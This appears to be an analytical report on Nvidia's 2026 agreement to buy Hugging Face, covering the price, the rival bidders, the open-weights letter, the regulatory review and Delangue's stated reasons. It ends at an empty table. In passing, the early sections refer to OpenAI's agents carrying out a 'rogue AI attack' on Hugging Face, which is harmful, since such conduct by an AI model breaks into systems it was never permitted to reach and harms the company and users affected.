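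Delangue asked for computing power rather than cash, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. For that reason, and because the computing power was meant for the community's security work, the request doesn't contradict his reported statement in June that Hugging Face had no need to raise money.

It was still a very large request for a company of Hugging Face's size. The sum equalled the annual run-rate that Delangue had announced in June, and about a quarter of all the money the company had ever raised from investors. OpenAI's own investigation had used 3 million hours of GPU time by early August. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million. Delangue was asking for roughly 7 to 25 times as much.

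At Hugging Face's listed price, $100 million would rent about 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. OpenAI could have met the request more cheaply with credit for its own models. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI makes a 70% margin on the computing it sells, so $100 million of credit might have cost the company about $30 million.

OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin. On 31 July Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations". Asked whether Hugging Face would sue if it didn't get the computing power, he said "We don't want to", and described the company as "a tiny startup with like 200 people" without the legal resources or the will for a court case. He also reminded viewers that the attack was a crime, as Novak (2026) notes in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*.

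OpenAI later partly met the request for traces. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, and it had also given about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But Delangue had wanted the whole research community to have the traces, and had told CBS they should include what the engineers asked the agents to do. Forlini notes that OpenAI left the agents' instructions out of its report.

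Her article mentions no agreement on computing power, a month after Delangue asked for it. OpenAI had probably not agreed by then, although the companies could have reached a deal privately or later. Hugging Face may find it more awkward to press OpenAI for computing power once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, because OpenAI is one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

### The open letter

On 24 July, the day before Delangue posted his requests, 25 companies and other organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Four days earlier, news had emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

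Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) sets out the signatories' case, starting with the free software that programmers began sharing in the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that American leadership in AI will depend more on how widely people use it than on having the single best model. Open-weight models let a university or a small business use advanced AI without training its own. They also create competition among model makers, cloud companies and chip makers, and make it easier for customers to change suppliers.

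Opponents worry that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories concede the point but say that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength. They add that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect.

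Both sides of the debate over open models could cite the break-in. The attacking models were closed and one was unreleased, while the model that helped Hugging Face investigate was open. On the other hand, OpenAI could shut down its own models once it knew what they were doing, which nobody could do with a dangerous model that thousands of people had already copied.

The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help startups and researchers get computing power. They also asked it not to treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft in itself.

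Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the outcome. Delangue told CNBC that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the Hub over the previous year (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). A ban could have removed many of the site's most popular files, at least for American users.

Hugging Face and Nvidia signed the letter. Nolan writes that Delangue and Huang signed it, but the published list contains only organisations. As chief executive, Delangue presumably approved Hugging Face's signature, and he cited the letter favourably on CBS on 2 August.

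By 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). NVIDIA gives a looser figure of "more than 200".

Huang was the letter's most prominent supporter. Fortune (2026) reported that he used his first post on X to promote it, writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Delangue later said that Huang had "led" the letter.

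### What ties them to the sale

At the press briefing on 3 September, Delangue explained the timing of the sale by saying that "this summer the planets aligned". Forlini infers that he was "likely" referring partly to Huang's letter. She also guesses that the break-in made Hugging Face better known and helped to "coax a big offer out of Nvidia".

Delangue has partly confirmed the first guess. In an interview the same day, CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), he called the letter "another example of the alignment" between the companies. He also confirmed that the letter came out before the companies began discussing a sale, so the talks started after 24 July.

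But "another example" suggests the letter strengthened an opinion Delangue already held. In his X post announcing the sale, which Solmaz (2026) reproduces, he recalled naming Nvidia the "King of American open-source AI" earlier in the year. He gave Nvidia's contributions to the Hub, which began well before July, as a reason for working with the company.

Nvidia's signature on the letter also does not set it apart as a buyer. Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and IBM, which had all invested in Hugging Face alongside Nvidia in 2023, had signed by 3 August. If a signature showed alignment, Hugging Face already had six aligned shareholders. Huang's personal role did more to distinguish Nvidia.

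The possible ban on Chinese models suggests a more practical link. If Delangue feared new restrictions, he might have wanted an owner with more influence in Washington than a 200-person company could have. He did not give this reason on CNBC or in his X post, so it is speculation.

Delangue was less clear about whether the break-in led to the sale. When CNBC's Becky Quick asked him directly if it had been the catalyst, he neither confirmed nor denied it. He replied that "what we realized is that we needed open models", then moved on to a wider choice between renting AI from a few companies and owning it.

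Delangue had made the same case for open models on CBS a month earlier, so he didn't invent it to justify the sale. But it doesn't explain the sale well. He had been running a company devoted to open models for years before the attack. His staff needed an open model to investigate the attack, but they used a free one on computers they already controlled, so they didn't need a new owner to get it.

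The break-in may also have affected him by showing how little power Hugging Face had over a much larger company. He had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and had no obvious way to make it provide this. In September he wrote that open-source AI "needs more compute, more support, more collaboration and more visibility", and that this was why he had gone to Huang. He may have been seeking from Nvidia the computing power that OpenAI wouldn't give him.

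Delangue has not said so. His July request was for cyber defence, while his September post was about growth, and in it he mentioned neither the break-in nor the letter. Nor did his co-founder Thomas Wolf in his own post, as Forlini quotes it. The theory is also less likely because about 1,100 rented chips would have done little to help Hugging Face reach 100 million users. Delangue would have had much the same reason to look for a bigger backer even if OpenAI had agreed.

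Forlini's guess that publicity helped to bring in a big offer is also doubtful, because Nvidia already knew Hugging Face as a shareholder and Delangue says he approached Huang. The publicity could still have raised the price by attracting other buyers. Huang told CNBC that there were other bidders, but neither he nor Delangue connected them with the break-in.

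## August and September 2026: from takeover interest to a signed sale

On 23 August, Business Insider reported that Hugging Face was exploring a sale. Reporters disagreed about how far the talks had got until Nvidia announced on 3 September that it was the buyer.

### The leaks

According to SiliconANGLE, people familiar with the process told Business Insider that Hugging Face had brought in a bank to sound out potential buyers, and that a sale could value the company at $13 billion or more. The talks were at an early stage, and the report named no bidder.

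On the evening of 26 August, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the agreement. Business Insider reported serious talks at a valuation above $13 billion but said the companies had not signed anything, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). On 27 August, Nolan's Fortune article, *Nvidia nears $12.9 billion deal to buy open-source AI platform, Hugging Face* (2026), noted that the talks could still fall apart, but the same page also carried a second headline saying that Nvidia "agrees to buy" the company.

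Nvidia and Hugging Face signed a binding contract on 2 September, according to INDmoney's *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. So Business Insider was right that nothing had been signed in August, and The Information was right about the buyer and the price. The Information's source probably meant that the companies had agreed on the main terms and their lawyers were still finishing the contract.

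Business Insider's first report is harder to fit into this timetable. If the talks were still at an early stage on Sunday, the companies were unlikely to agree on a price by Wednesday. The $13 billion figure was also within 1% of what Nvidia eventually agreed to pay, which suggests that Nvidia had already made an offer. The sources may have had slightly outdated information. They may also have wanted other companies to know what price they had to beat, a common reason for leaking a sale, but nobody outside Business Insider knows who they were.

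### Who approached whom

Delangue told CNBC that he went to Huang. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) quotes him as saying "That's why we went to talk to Jensen" after listing what the platform needed. Huang gives the same account in NVIDIA's announcement, writing that "Clem came to me as he considered the next chapter" of the company.

Deutscher cites a CNBC report that the talks had started a few weeks before 3 September, so the approach probably came between late July and mid-August, after the open letter of 24 July. If so, at most 40 days passed between the approach and the signing. That is quick for a purchase of this size, although Nvidia had been a shareholder for three years and already knew the business.

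Both men have reasons to tell the story this way. Nvidia needs regulators to approve the purchase, and it looks less threatening as the buyer Delangue chose than as a company that set out to capture the Hub. Delangue would presumably rather have sought the deal than given in to one. But inventing the story would be risky, because Hugging Face's directors and its bank would know the truth, and regulators can demand the emails.

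Hugging Face is private, so there is no public, dated history of the negotiations like the one shareholders usually receive when a buyer takes over a listed company. The two men's accounts agree and no report contradicts them, so Delangue probably did approach Huang.

However, Delangue's approach to Huang may not have started the sale. In late August, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B* that Nvidia was believed to have joined the contest after Salesforce expressed interest in a takeover. If that is right, Delangue may have gone to Huang because another company was already interested in buying Hugging Face. Huang's remark about "the next chapter" would fit this account, since it implies that Delangue was already thinking about the company's future when he called.

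Delangue might instead have spoken to Huang first, and the bank might then have contacted Salesforce and others to find out whether anyone would pay more. Boards often do this before they accept an offer, so that shareholders can't complain later that the company sold for too little. Deutscher's order of events is the only one reported, but she doesn't say where it comes from.

If Salesforce moved first, Delangue told the truth about approaching Huang but left out an important part of the story. He would have been choosing between two possible owners and staying independent. If he went to Huang without any prompting, the decision to give up independence was more clearly his own.

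### Salesforce, Microsoft and the question of an auction

Salesforce is the only rival bidder that the press has linked to the sale in even limited detail. It was already a shareholder, having led Hugging Face's 2023 funding round. In August Deutscher wrote that Salesforce had "expressed takeover interest", and by 3 September she was writing that it had reportedly sought to buy the company before Nvidia stepped in. The second claim is stronger, because a company can express interest without trying to buy. She gave no price and mentioned no formal offer in either article.

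The evidence about Microsoft is thinner. AlternativeTo's *Nvidia reportedly in talks to buy open-source AI platform Hugging Face* (2026), a news item on a software directory, says that Microsoft reportedly met Hugging Face and that their discussions had ended by late August. Microsoft owns GitHub, the site people most often compare the Hub to, so its interest would be unsurprising.

Huang told CNBC that there were other bidders. His statement is better evidence of competition because he took part in the deal, but he didn't name the bidders, and a buyer paying a high price has some reason to mention that others wanted the company too.

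In a formal auction, a bank sends several companies the same information about a business and invites them to bid by a deadline. The Next Web writes that Hugging Face ran "a process", the usual term in finance for an organised sale. The involvement of a bank and the interest from several companies also suggest an auction. But nobody has reported a deadline, a second round of bidding or the size of any other offer, and Delangue describes seeking out one particular buyer. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face let several companies compete while its chief executive already preferred Nvidia.

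The most useful missing fact is the size of any rival offer. If Delangue turned down a higher offer from Salesforce, that would strongly support his claim that Nvidia was the best home for the company. Outsiders could infer much less about his preferences if Nvidia made the highest offer.

### What Nvidia agreed to pay

Nvidia set out the terms in an 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the summary in Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and has set aside up to $1 billion in share awards for Hugging Face employees who join Nvidia.

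The headline price of $12.93 billion combines $11.9 billion for the company itself with a retention programme of about $1 billion in shares, promised to employees who stay after the takeover. If some employees leave early, Nvidia will presumably hand out fewer shares, so the headline figure is best read as a maximum.

The awards are very large for a company that Delangue described in July as having "like 200 people". If everyone joined Nvidia and shared the whole $1 billion equally, each would get about $5 million. The split will surely be uneven, with senior engineers and managers getting far more than others. The Next Web reports that Delangue and the rest of the founding team are staying, but how much of the programme is meant for them is not public.

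In its summary, Fox Business doesn't say whether shareholders will receive cash, Nvidia shares or a mixture. Cash would give them a known amount, but the value of a fixed number of Nvidia shares would change with the share price until the deal closes, which could be ten months after the signing. Nvidia could easily pay in cash. It had just reported quarterly net income of $59.7 billion, according to TechSpot, so $11.9 billion is about 18 days of profit.

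The companies that invested $235 million in 2023 will get about $620 million if their combined 5.2% stake has not shrunk and all shares receive the same price. They include Salesforce and three of Nvidia's competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Early investors did far better. The Next Web mentions a report, from before the final price was known, that Kevin Durant's $250,000 stake was worth around $60 million, or 240 times what he paid.

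The people who made the models on the Hub get nothing from the sale, though much of what Nvidia is paying for is the collection they built. Eric Hartford, the developer of Dolphin, told Forlini that it was "unfortunate" Hugging Face had never found a way for model makers to earn money from their work. "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich," he said. Hugging Face had never promised them a share, and it stored and delivered their files for free.

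Nvidia also warned shareholders in its filing that government restrictions on AI models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business, according to Fox Business. This risk was more plausible than many listed in such filings, because Delangue had said that Chinese models made up 41% of the Hub's downloads over the previous year. Both companies had signed a letter in July opposing restrictions on open-weight models, and Nvidia now had another financial reason to oppose them.

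### The emoji in the price

Huang gave the exact price as $12,930,300,000, a strange figure for a company sale. It matches the emoji after which Hugging Face is named.

Computers store every character as a number, and an international standard called Unicode sets which number belongs to which character. The hugging face, 🤗, has the code 1F917. Unicode codes are in hexadecimal, a way of counting in sixteens in which the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15. In ordinary decimal numbers the code is:

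(1 × 65,536) + (15 × 4,096) + (9 × 256) + (1 × 16) + 7 = 129,303

Multiplying 129,303 by $100,000 gives $12,930,300,000 exactly.

Huang's post uses the emoji but doesn't mention the match. Forlini doesn't mention it either, although she gives the exact price and the origin of the company's name in the same paragraph. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because only one of the 10,000 multiples of $100,000 between $12.5 billion and $13.5 billion matches the emoji.

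If the match was a deliberate joke, the two sides must have adjusted a price that was already close to this one. The final figure is $69.7 million below $13 billion and $30.3 million above $12.9 billion, so the adjustment was probably less than 1%. The match depends on counting the retention programme at its full value.

### How the price compares

Most articles divide the headline price by Hugging Face's reported annual run-rate of $150 million and get a multiple of 86. The $11.9 billion for shareholders is fairer for most comparisons, because earlier valuations covered the company's shares but not future awards to its staff.

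| Compared with | Headline price ($12.93 billion) | Paid to shareholders ($11.9 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| August 2026 run-rate, $150 million | 86 times | 79 times |
| June 2026 run-rate, $100 million | 129 times | 119 times |
| Valuation in the refused offer, $7 billion | 1.85 times | 1.7 times |
| 2023 valuation, $4.5 billion | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

The Next Web says the sale price was close to twice the valuation in the refused offer. That fairly describes the headline figure, but the shareholders' part is only 70% higher than that valuation.

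Seventy-nine times revenue is far above the price of most software companies, which sell for less than twenty times theirs, but it is less unusual for Hugging Face. Victor and Efrati reported that investors in 2023 paid more than 100 times annualized revenue. Sacra puts the run-rate at $81 million at the end of 2025, so the $7 billion valuation Hugging Face reportedly refused was about 86 times revenue.

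On these figures, Nvidia may be paying shareholders slightly less per dollar of revenue than it offered less than a year earlier. That is surprising, because buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. If so, the higher price came entirely from Hugging Face's growth. But both run-rates are uncertain. If a more typical run-rate for the summer was $100 million, Nvidia is paying 119 times revenue, well above the multiple it reportedly offered before.

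Refusing the earlier investment turned out well for Hugging Face's shareholders. The company went without the $500 million, but they kept the 7.1% stake it would have bought, which is worth about $850 million at the sale price.

Nvidia probably did not base its price mainly on revenue. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, told Fortune that "valuation is important, but there is a scarcity in the Hugging Face asset". In other words, Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing AI models, and a buyer could not find an equivalent elsewhere. Buyers were also paying high prices for similar businesses. On 19 August, four days before the first report of a Hugging Face sale, the payments company Stripe agreed to pay a reported $7.5 billion for OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. SiliconANGLE points out that Hugging Face and OpenRouter both sit between developers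 and the firms that supply models.

The Next Web calls the Hugging Face purchase Nvidia's biggest acquisition by far, ahead of the $6.9 billion Nvidia paid for the networking company Mellanox. Fortune ranks it second, behind a deal of roughly $20 billion in December 2025 involving the chip startup Groq. Both can be right, because Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its people but did not buy the whole company. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, described that sum as a small fraction of the cash Nvidia expected to generate.

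### Signed but not closed

Nvidia becomes the owner of Hugging Face only at closing, when it pays and the shares change hands. Until then, the two companies have to operate separately. The Next Web wrote on 3 September that neither company had given a closing date, but Nvidia says in its filing that it expects to close in the first half of 2027.

Competition authorities could delay or stop the deal. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Such inquiries are normal for large takeovers and don't mean that the government will sue.

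In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, for $40 billion. The deal collapsed about a year and a half later, in early 2022, after authorities in the United States and Europe objected. The Next Web sees a related problem with Hugging Face, whose value also depends on serving companies that compete with Nvidia. If the Hugging Face review took as long as Arm's, it would run into 2028.

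On 4 December, the companies were still aiming to close the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

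## Why Delangue agreed to sell: his reasons and the other explanations

On the day Nvidia announced the purchase, Delangue said that open-source AI needed more resources, that he had come to trust Nvidia, and that the sale would help stop a few companies from controlling AI. Others have pointed to the price, rival bidders, investors who wanted their money back, and fear that the AI boom was about to end.

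### More resources, more scale, more visibility

Delangue told CNBC that over the summer Hugging Face had realised open-source AI was at a turning point and "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility". He and his colleagues went to Huang and said they wanted to "make open source AI big", and Huang answered "let's do it". The same day, Delangue told reporters on a call that Nvidia's support would let the company "think about the next 10 years", according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*.

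The industry analyst Zeus Kerravala agrees that the Hub was short of money. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, Kerravala (2026) lists the costs of running it, including storage, bandwidth, security scanning and tools for testing models, and calls covering them from about $150 million a year a "structural problem". The July break-in supports his view somewhat, since security is one of those costs. But Hugging Face was close to breaking even, so it could evidently pay for the service it already offered. Kerravala's argument is stronger as a claim that the company couldn't afford to add to that service.

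Hugging Face had also grown very fast without a rich owner. It had roughly 2 million users at the time of its 2023 funding round, according to Salesforce Ventures, which led the round. Three years later it had 18 million, and it had taken no outside investment in between. At the same growth rate, it would pass 100 million in about two years and four months, within the "next few years" that Delangue gave himself. Percentage growth usually slows as a site gets bigger, so this estimate is optimistic, but it suggests that Hugging Face could have got a long way towards its target alone.

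Delangue's June statement that the company had no need to raise money doesn't rule out its needing more resources for a big expansion. But a company that wants to expand would normally sell some new shares. At a valuation of $12 billion, a 10% stake would have brought in $1.2 billion, three times as much as Hugging Face had ever raised. None of the $11.9 billion Nvidia is paying shareholders goes into Hugging Face's budget. Neither man told CNBC how much Nvidia would spend on the platform.

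A contract with Nvidia for cheap computing power was another option, and the two companies already ran a joint GPU service. Huang told CNBC that when Delangue came to him, his first thought was "I really wish that they would continue on a standalone basis". He has a reason to sound reluctant, because competition authorities have to approve the purchase. But if he meant it, Nvidia would probably have been willing to help an independent Hugging Face.

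Delangue's remark about the next ten years is his best answer to why he didn't just raise money. A funding round typically lasts a startup a few years, and its investors eventually expect a sale or a stock market listing. Nvidia makes so much money that it could pay for the Hub indefinitely, and Hugging Face's managers could start projects that would take a decade to produce results. In exchange, they would lose the power to decide whether the funding continues.

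Visibility is a weaker reason for a sale, because Huang had already promoted open models in his first post on X in July, when Nvidia owned only a small part of Hugging Face.

Delangue's co-founders have added little to his account. Wolf called the company's history "a wild ride" in his post on X and said the founders had never expected the field to grow so much, according to Forlini, but the words she quotes give no reason for selling. The Next Web ends a profile of Wolf by saying that he sees the problem as a lack of access, not money. This would be hard to reconcile with Delangue's case for more resources, but the words are the journalist's, and the interview took place before the companies announced the sale. Chaumond appears to have given no public explanation.

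### Why he came to trust Nvidia

Delangue told reporters that over the summer "our confidence grew tremendously" and that Nvidia came to look like "the perfect home for us". This change of view could explain why he accepted Nvidia as an owner months after refusing it as a large investor, if Nvidia did something in the meantime to earn his trust.

Parekh (2026), in *Nvidia Buys the ‘Home Shelf’ of Open AI, Hugging Face*, describes how Huang was supporting open models by July. Nvidia was funding startups such as Reflection and Thinking Machines, and it had formed a coalition of companies around Nemotron, its own family of open models. Huang had also backed the open letter and assembled the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Hugging Face joined as a founding member. So Delangue had better evidence of Nvidia's intentions in August than he'd had the previous year, though this support also helps Nvidia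 sell chips.

Delangue's and Huang's aims differ more than Delangue's phrase "the alignment is obvious" suggests. Delangue told CNBC that he wanted people to own and build AI instead of renting it from a few companies with closed models. Minutes later, on the same programme, Huang said, "I recommend that people use closed models as much as they can". He called them "incredibly good" and said Nvidia's staff used several products built on them. In his view, open models are for organisations that need to protect their data and expertise, or to keep control for legal or national reasons.

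Huang has a strong interest in open models. He said that cloud providers account for only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. But he wants both open and closed models to grow, while Delangue wants open models to keep closed ones in check. Their goals are compatible unless helping open models would reduce Nvidia's sales to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Delangue's confidence also depended partly on Huang himself, who left Nvidia's leadership in November, before the sale closed. Delangue responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026).

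### Does the sale spread power or concentrate it?

Earlier in 2026, Delangue told the Financial Times that open models help fight concentration of power, which he called "the biggest risk in AI". John Borthwick quotes the remark approvingly in an essay on the sale. His firm, Betaworks, was Hugging Face's first investor and will make money from the sale.

A few months after that remark, Delangue agreed to sell Hugging Face, the main website for open models, to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. When reporters asked about competition law, he said the purchase would help "to avoid too much concentration of power". According to Fierce Network, he argued that power currently lies with the companies that sell access to closed models, and that an open Hub backed by Nvidia would give them "some healthy competition". Borthwick (2026) makes the same case in *Hugging Face + Nvidia* and says the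 alternative is an industry that two labs dominate.

Their argument is right about model makers. If more businesses could run a good open model themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less power to set prices or decide who may use AI. But those businesses would still need chips, so the growth of open models could strengthen Nvidia. One analyst argued in Axios that Nvidia benefits when competition makes models and cloud computing cheaper, because "more value will accrue to the semiconductor layer".

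Delangue could reply that power over models is more dangerous than power over chips, because a chip maker doesn't decide what questions a model will answer and can't switch off a model that runs in somebody else's building. That position is reasonable but narrower than the claim that the sale spreads power in general. A company that controls the supply of scarce chips can still decide who gets to build large models and who has to wait.

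An open Hub limits its owner's control, because people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever Nvidia does to the website. But Nvidia could influence which new models visitors see first and which chips those models run well on from the day of release. Whether the Hub spreads power therefore depends partly on who owns it.

### If 7% was too much, why accept 100%?

In January, Hugging Face objected to having a single dominant investor, though Nvidia's stake would have been only about 7%. If a stake that size threatened the company's independence, selling all the shares seems a far greater threat.

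Delangue has partly answered this by separating independence from neutrality. He told CNBC that Hugging Face would continue to run as an independent, neutral platform inside Nvidia. A company can be neutral if its owner wants it to be, so if Delangue valued independence mainly because it protected neutrality, he could give it up once he trusted Nvidia to protect neutrality. But the January statement was about who could influence the company's decisions, and a company wholly owned by Nvidia is not independent in that sense, however much day-to-day freedom its managers have.

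A better defence is that a large minority investor would have had influence over Hugging Face without much reason to spend more money on it. If Nvidia spent $100 million improving the Hub and this made Hugging Face worth $200 million more, a 7% stake would gain only $14 million in value, leaving Nvidia $86 million worse off. As the sole owner, Nvidia would gain the full $200 million, so the spending would be worthwhile. Hugging Face might have accepted a dominant shareholder's influence and still had to find most of its money elsewhere.

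This is a good reason to think Nvidia will invest more as an owner, but it doesn't explain why Hugging Face refused the $500 million, which would also have been new money. Owners have no duty to keep funding what they buy. The Next Web reports that Nvidia scaled back its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, about a year before agreeing to buy Hugging Face. If a future Nvidia chief executive decides that the Hub costs too much, Hugging Face's founders will no longer have the final say.

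Nvidia argues that it would lose what it paid for if it drove users away. Justin Boitano, its vice president for enterprise AI, told reporters that the company was "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral" because the Hub can't grow without developers' trust. The price supports this claim. According to Futurum Group, a price this far above revenue makes sense only if Nvidia is paying for developers' attention and for future influence over how models reach users. Nvidia would lose much more than a small shareholder if those developers left.

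How well this protects users depends on how easily they can leave. State of AI's *Hugging Face Just Sold for a Lower Multiple Than It Raised At* (2026) says the community could set up a credible copy of the site "over a long weekend". Delangue has pointed out that much of Hugging Face's technology is open source, according to Channel Insider, so other people could copy the code. Switching a program to another site can also be simple. The company's library connects to huggingface.co unless the user changes one setting, according to noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*.

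Copying the files would be much harder, because storing them all would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. Noze adds that copying only a model's weights omits the instructions for running it and the compressed versions other people have made.

A discussion on Hugging Face's site shows the difficulty. In *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, NitrAI says the site appealed to users as a neutral place to test models on any chip, and calls for a network in which users store and share the files themselves. NitrAI was building one, but it was still in early testing. Another user replied that their trained models took up too much space to host elsewhere at a reasonable cost, and that they would probably publish on both sites if a rival appeared.

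The threat of losing users should therefore stop Nvidia from showing blatant bias against AMD. If it refused to host models prepared for AMD's chips, developers would notice within a day, and large model makers have the resources to move. A smaller bias, such as releasing software for a new AMD chip a few weeks late, would be much less likely to make people leave.

Nvidia could also gain more from such a bias than it risked on the Hub. State of AI estimates that Nvidia's data centre business brings in about $356 billion a year. It argues that Nvidia got a bargain because the purchase would pay for itself within four years if owning the Hub protected 1% of this. That 1% is about $3.6 billion a year, or 24 times Hugging Face's annual run-rate, so Nvidia might accept some damage to the Hub to protect its chip sales. But it would lose the benefit if everyone left, so it would do best with a bias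 that few users noticed.

A company that didn't want a dominant investor would worry about this sort of influence. The replies give decent reasons to expect Nvidia to fund the Hub and avoid abusing it openly, but they don't show that Hugging Face will be freer from Nvidia's influence than it would have been with Nvidia as a 7% shareholder.

### The price and the payout

Delangue may have sold because Nvidia offered so much money. State of AI takes this view, arguing that Hugging Face was under no pressure to sell and that $12.9 billion was roughly the lowest price that would persuade a founder who had already shown he preferred independence. This assumes that the price persuaded him. If he sold because he wanted Nvidia's resources, he might have accepted less, and nobody outside the talks knows his minimum.

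The sale also gave the founders a strong financial reason to accept, which the earlier investment offer probably didn't. A founder with a hypothetical 10% of the shares would receive about $1.2 billion. But Delangue says he had refused many earlier offers to buy the company, which would also have paid him, although their size isn't public.

In an essay, the French publication Souveraine Tech blames both the investors and the founders. It accepts that investors' incentives help explain the sale but says they don't excuse it, because founders choose their investors, sit on the board and collect the money. It adds that founders who build a company by talking about community and independence take on a responsibility to live up to those words. This moral criticism could be fair even if Delangue's stated reasons were sincere.

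Some investors had waited a long time for a return. Betaworks backed the company in 2016, and venture funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years. Borthwick and Salesforce Ventures both warmly welcomed the sale, but investors can welcome a profitable sale without having pushed for it. No report describes shareholders pressing Delangue to sell.

Employees also had a reason to want a sale, because shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. When CNBC asked about the retention programme of up to $1 billion, Huang confirmed it and said "the talent is everything". Delangue declined to comment.

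But Hugging Face could have paid investors and employees without giving up control. It could have arranged for new investors to buy their shares, as private companies sometimes do. It could also have listed on the stock market, as Delangue had once hoped, though that would have been slower and riskier for a company that wasn't yet reliably profitable. The wish for a payout helps explain why shareholders would approve a sale, but it doesn't explain as well why Delangue went looking for a single owner.

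### Fear of a bubble

Some online commenters thought the founders were cashing out before AI prices collapsed. Delangue's November 2025 warning about a bubble gave them some grounds for this, and he acknowledged that a crash could affect Hugging Face, according to Dataconomy.

He still expected companies to use AI, but thought they would move to smaller, specialised models that were cheaper and could run on their own computers. He said a bank's chatbot doesn't need to tell customers about the meaning of life. Companies could find these smaller models on the Hub, so he may have expected a crash to hurt OpenAI much more than Hugging Face.

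The timing also counts against this explanation. Delangue gave his warning around the time Hugging Face reportedly refused Nvidia's $500 million. Someone mainly worried about a crash would have had good reason to take the money then. He could have become more worried by August, but he has not said so.

The sale may not protect much against a crash, either. Anyone paid in Nvidia shares, including employees who stay for the retention programme, would still be exposed, because few companies depend more on AI spending.

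### Could Hugging Face have raised money again?

Another theory from the online discussions is that Hugging Face would have struggled to justify ever higher valuations. An investor who bought in at $12 billion and hoped to triple their money would need the company to reach $36 billion. Even at 20 times revenue, a generous price for a software company, Hugging Face would need $1.8 billion in annual revenue, 12 times its run-rate in August.

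But Hugging Face could probably have raised a large sum at a lower valuation. Its revenue was growing fast, and Salesforce Ventures recalls that the 2023 round was so competitive that its team flew to Paris to win the deal. Hugging Face could have tried to split a new round among several companies again, so that no single investor became dominant.

Hugging Face could probably have raised money instead, but a takeover might still have looked better because investors might not have matched Nvidia's price. A buyer can pay more than an investor because it can use the business to increase its own sales. For example, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models. According to State of AI, the price was more than five times the roughly $1.3 billion at which investors had valued OpenRouter less than three months earlier.

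### The other bidders

Huang cited rival bidders in explaining the purchase. He told CNBC that he had wished Hugging Face would stay on its own, then added, "But there are other bidders, and $12.9 billion is what it took". He also said that Delangue came to see him and talked about "other companies who are interested in the company". If Huang remembered the order of events correctly, Delangue already knew by then that he could sell to somebody else.

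Delangue's statement that he "went to Jensen first" is compatible with this, because it doesn't rule out an earlier approach from another buyer.

Rival bids can't easily explain why Hugging Face was for sale, though they may well have raised the price and sped up the talks. A private company's board can turn down every bid, and Delangue says Hugging Face had done so before, unless shareholders have a contractual right to force a sale. Some investors negotiate that right, but Hugging Face's agreements with its shareholders aren't public.

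The bidders are more useful as evidence of what Delangue wanted from an owner. Salesforce, the best documented of them, has its own AI products to promote, so it would not have been perfectly neutral either. But it doesn't compete with AMD or Intel in chips, so it would have been the safer choice if Delangue's main concern had been to treat all chip makers alike. It could offer much less computing power than Nvidia and had done far less for open models. If Salesforce was willing to buy, Delangue's choice of Nvidia suggests that he cared more about the resources he talked about in September than about the influence Hugging Face had warned of in January.

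## Nvidia's promises of neutrality and Huang's departure before closing

In September Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model maker and to rival chip makers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had made those promises in public, resigned ten weeks later, months before Nvidia could take ownership of it.

### Four commitments

Nvidia made its commitments in the 8-K it filed about the purchase and in a post by Huang on 3 September. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a website that tracks executives' public promises, lists three commitments from the filing and a fourth that Huang added.

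| Commitment | 8-K | Huang's post | What Nvidia could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
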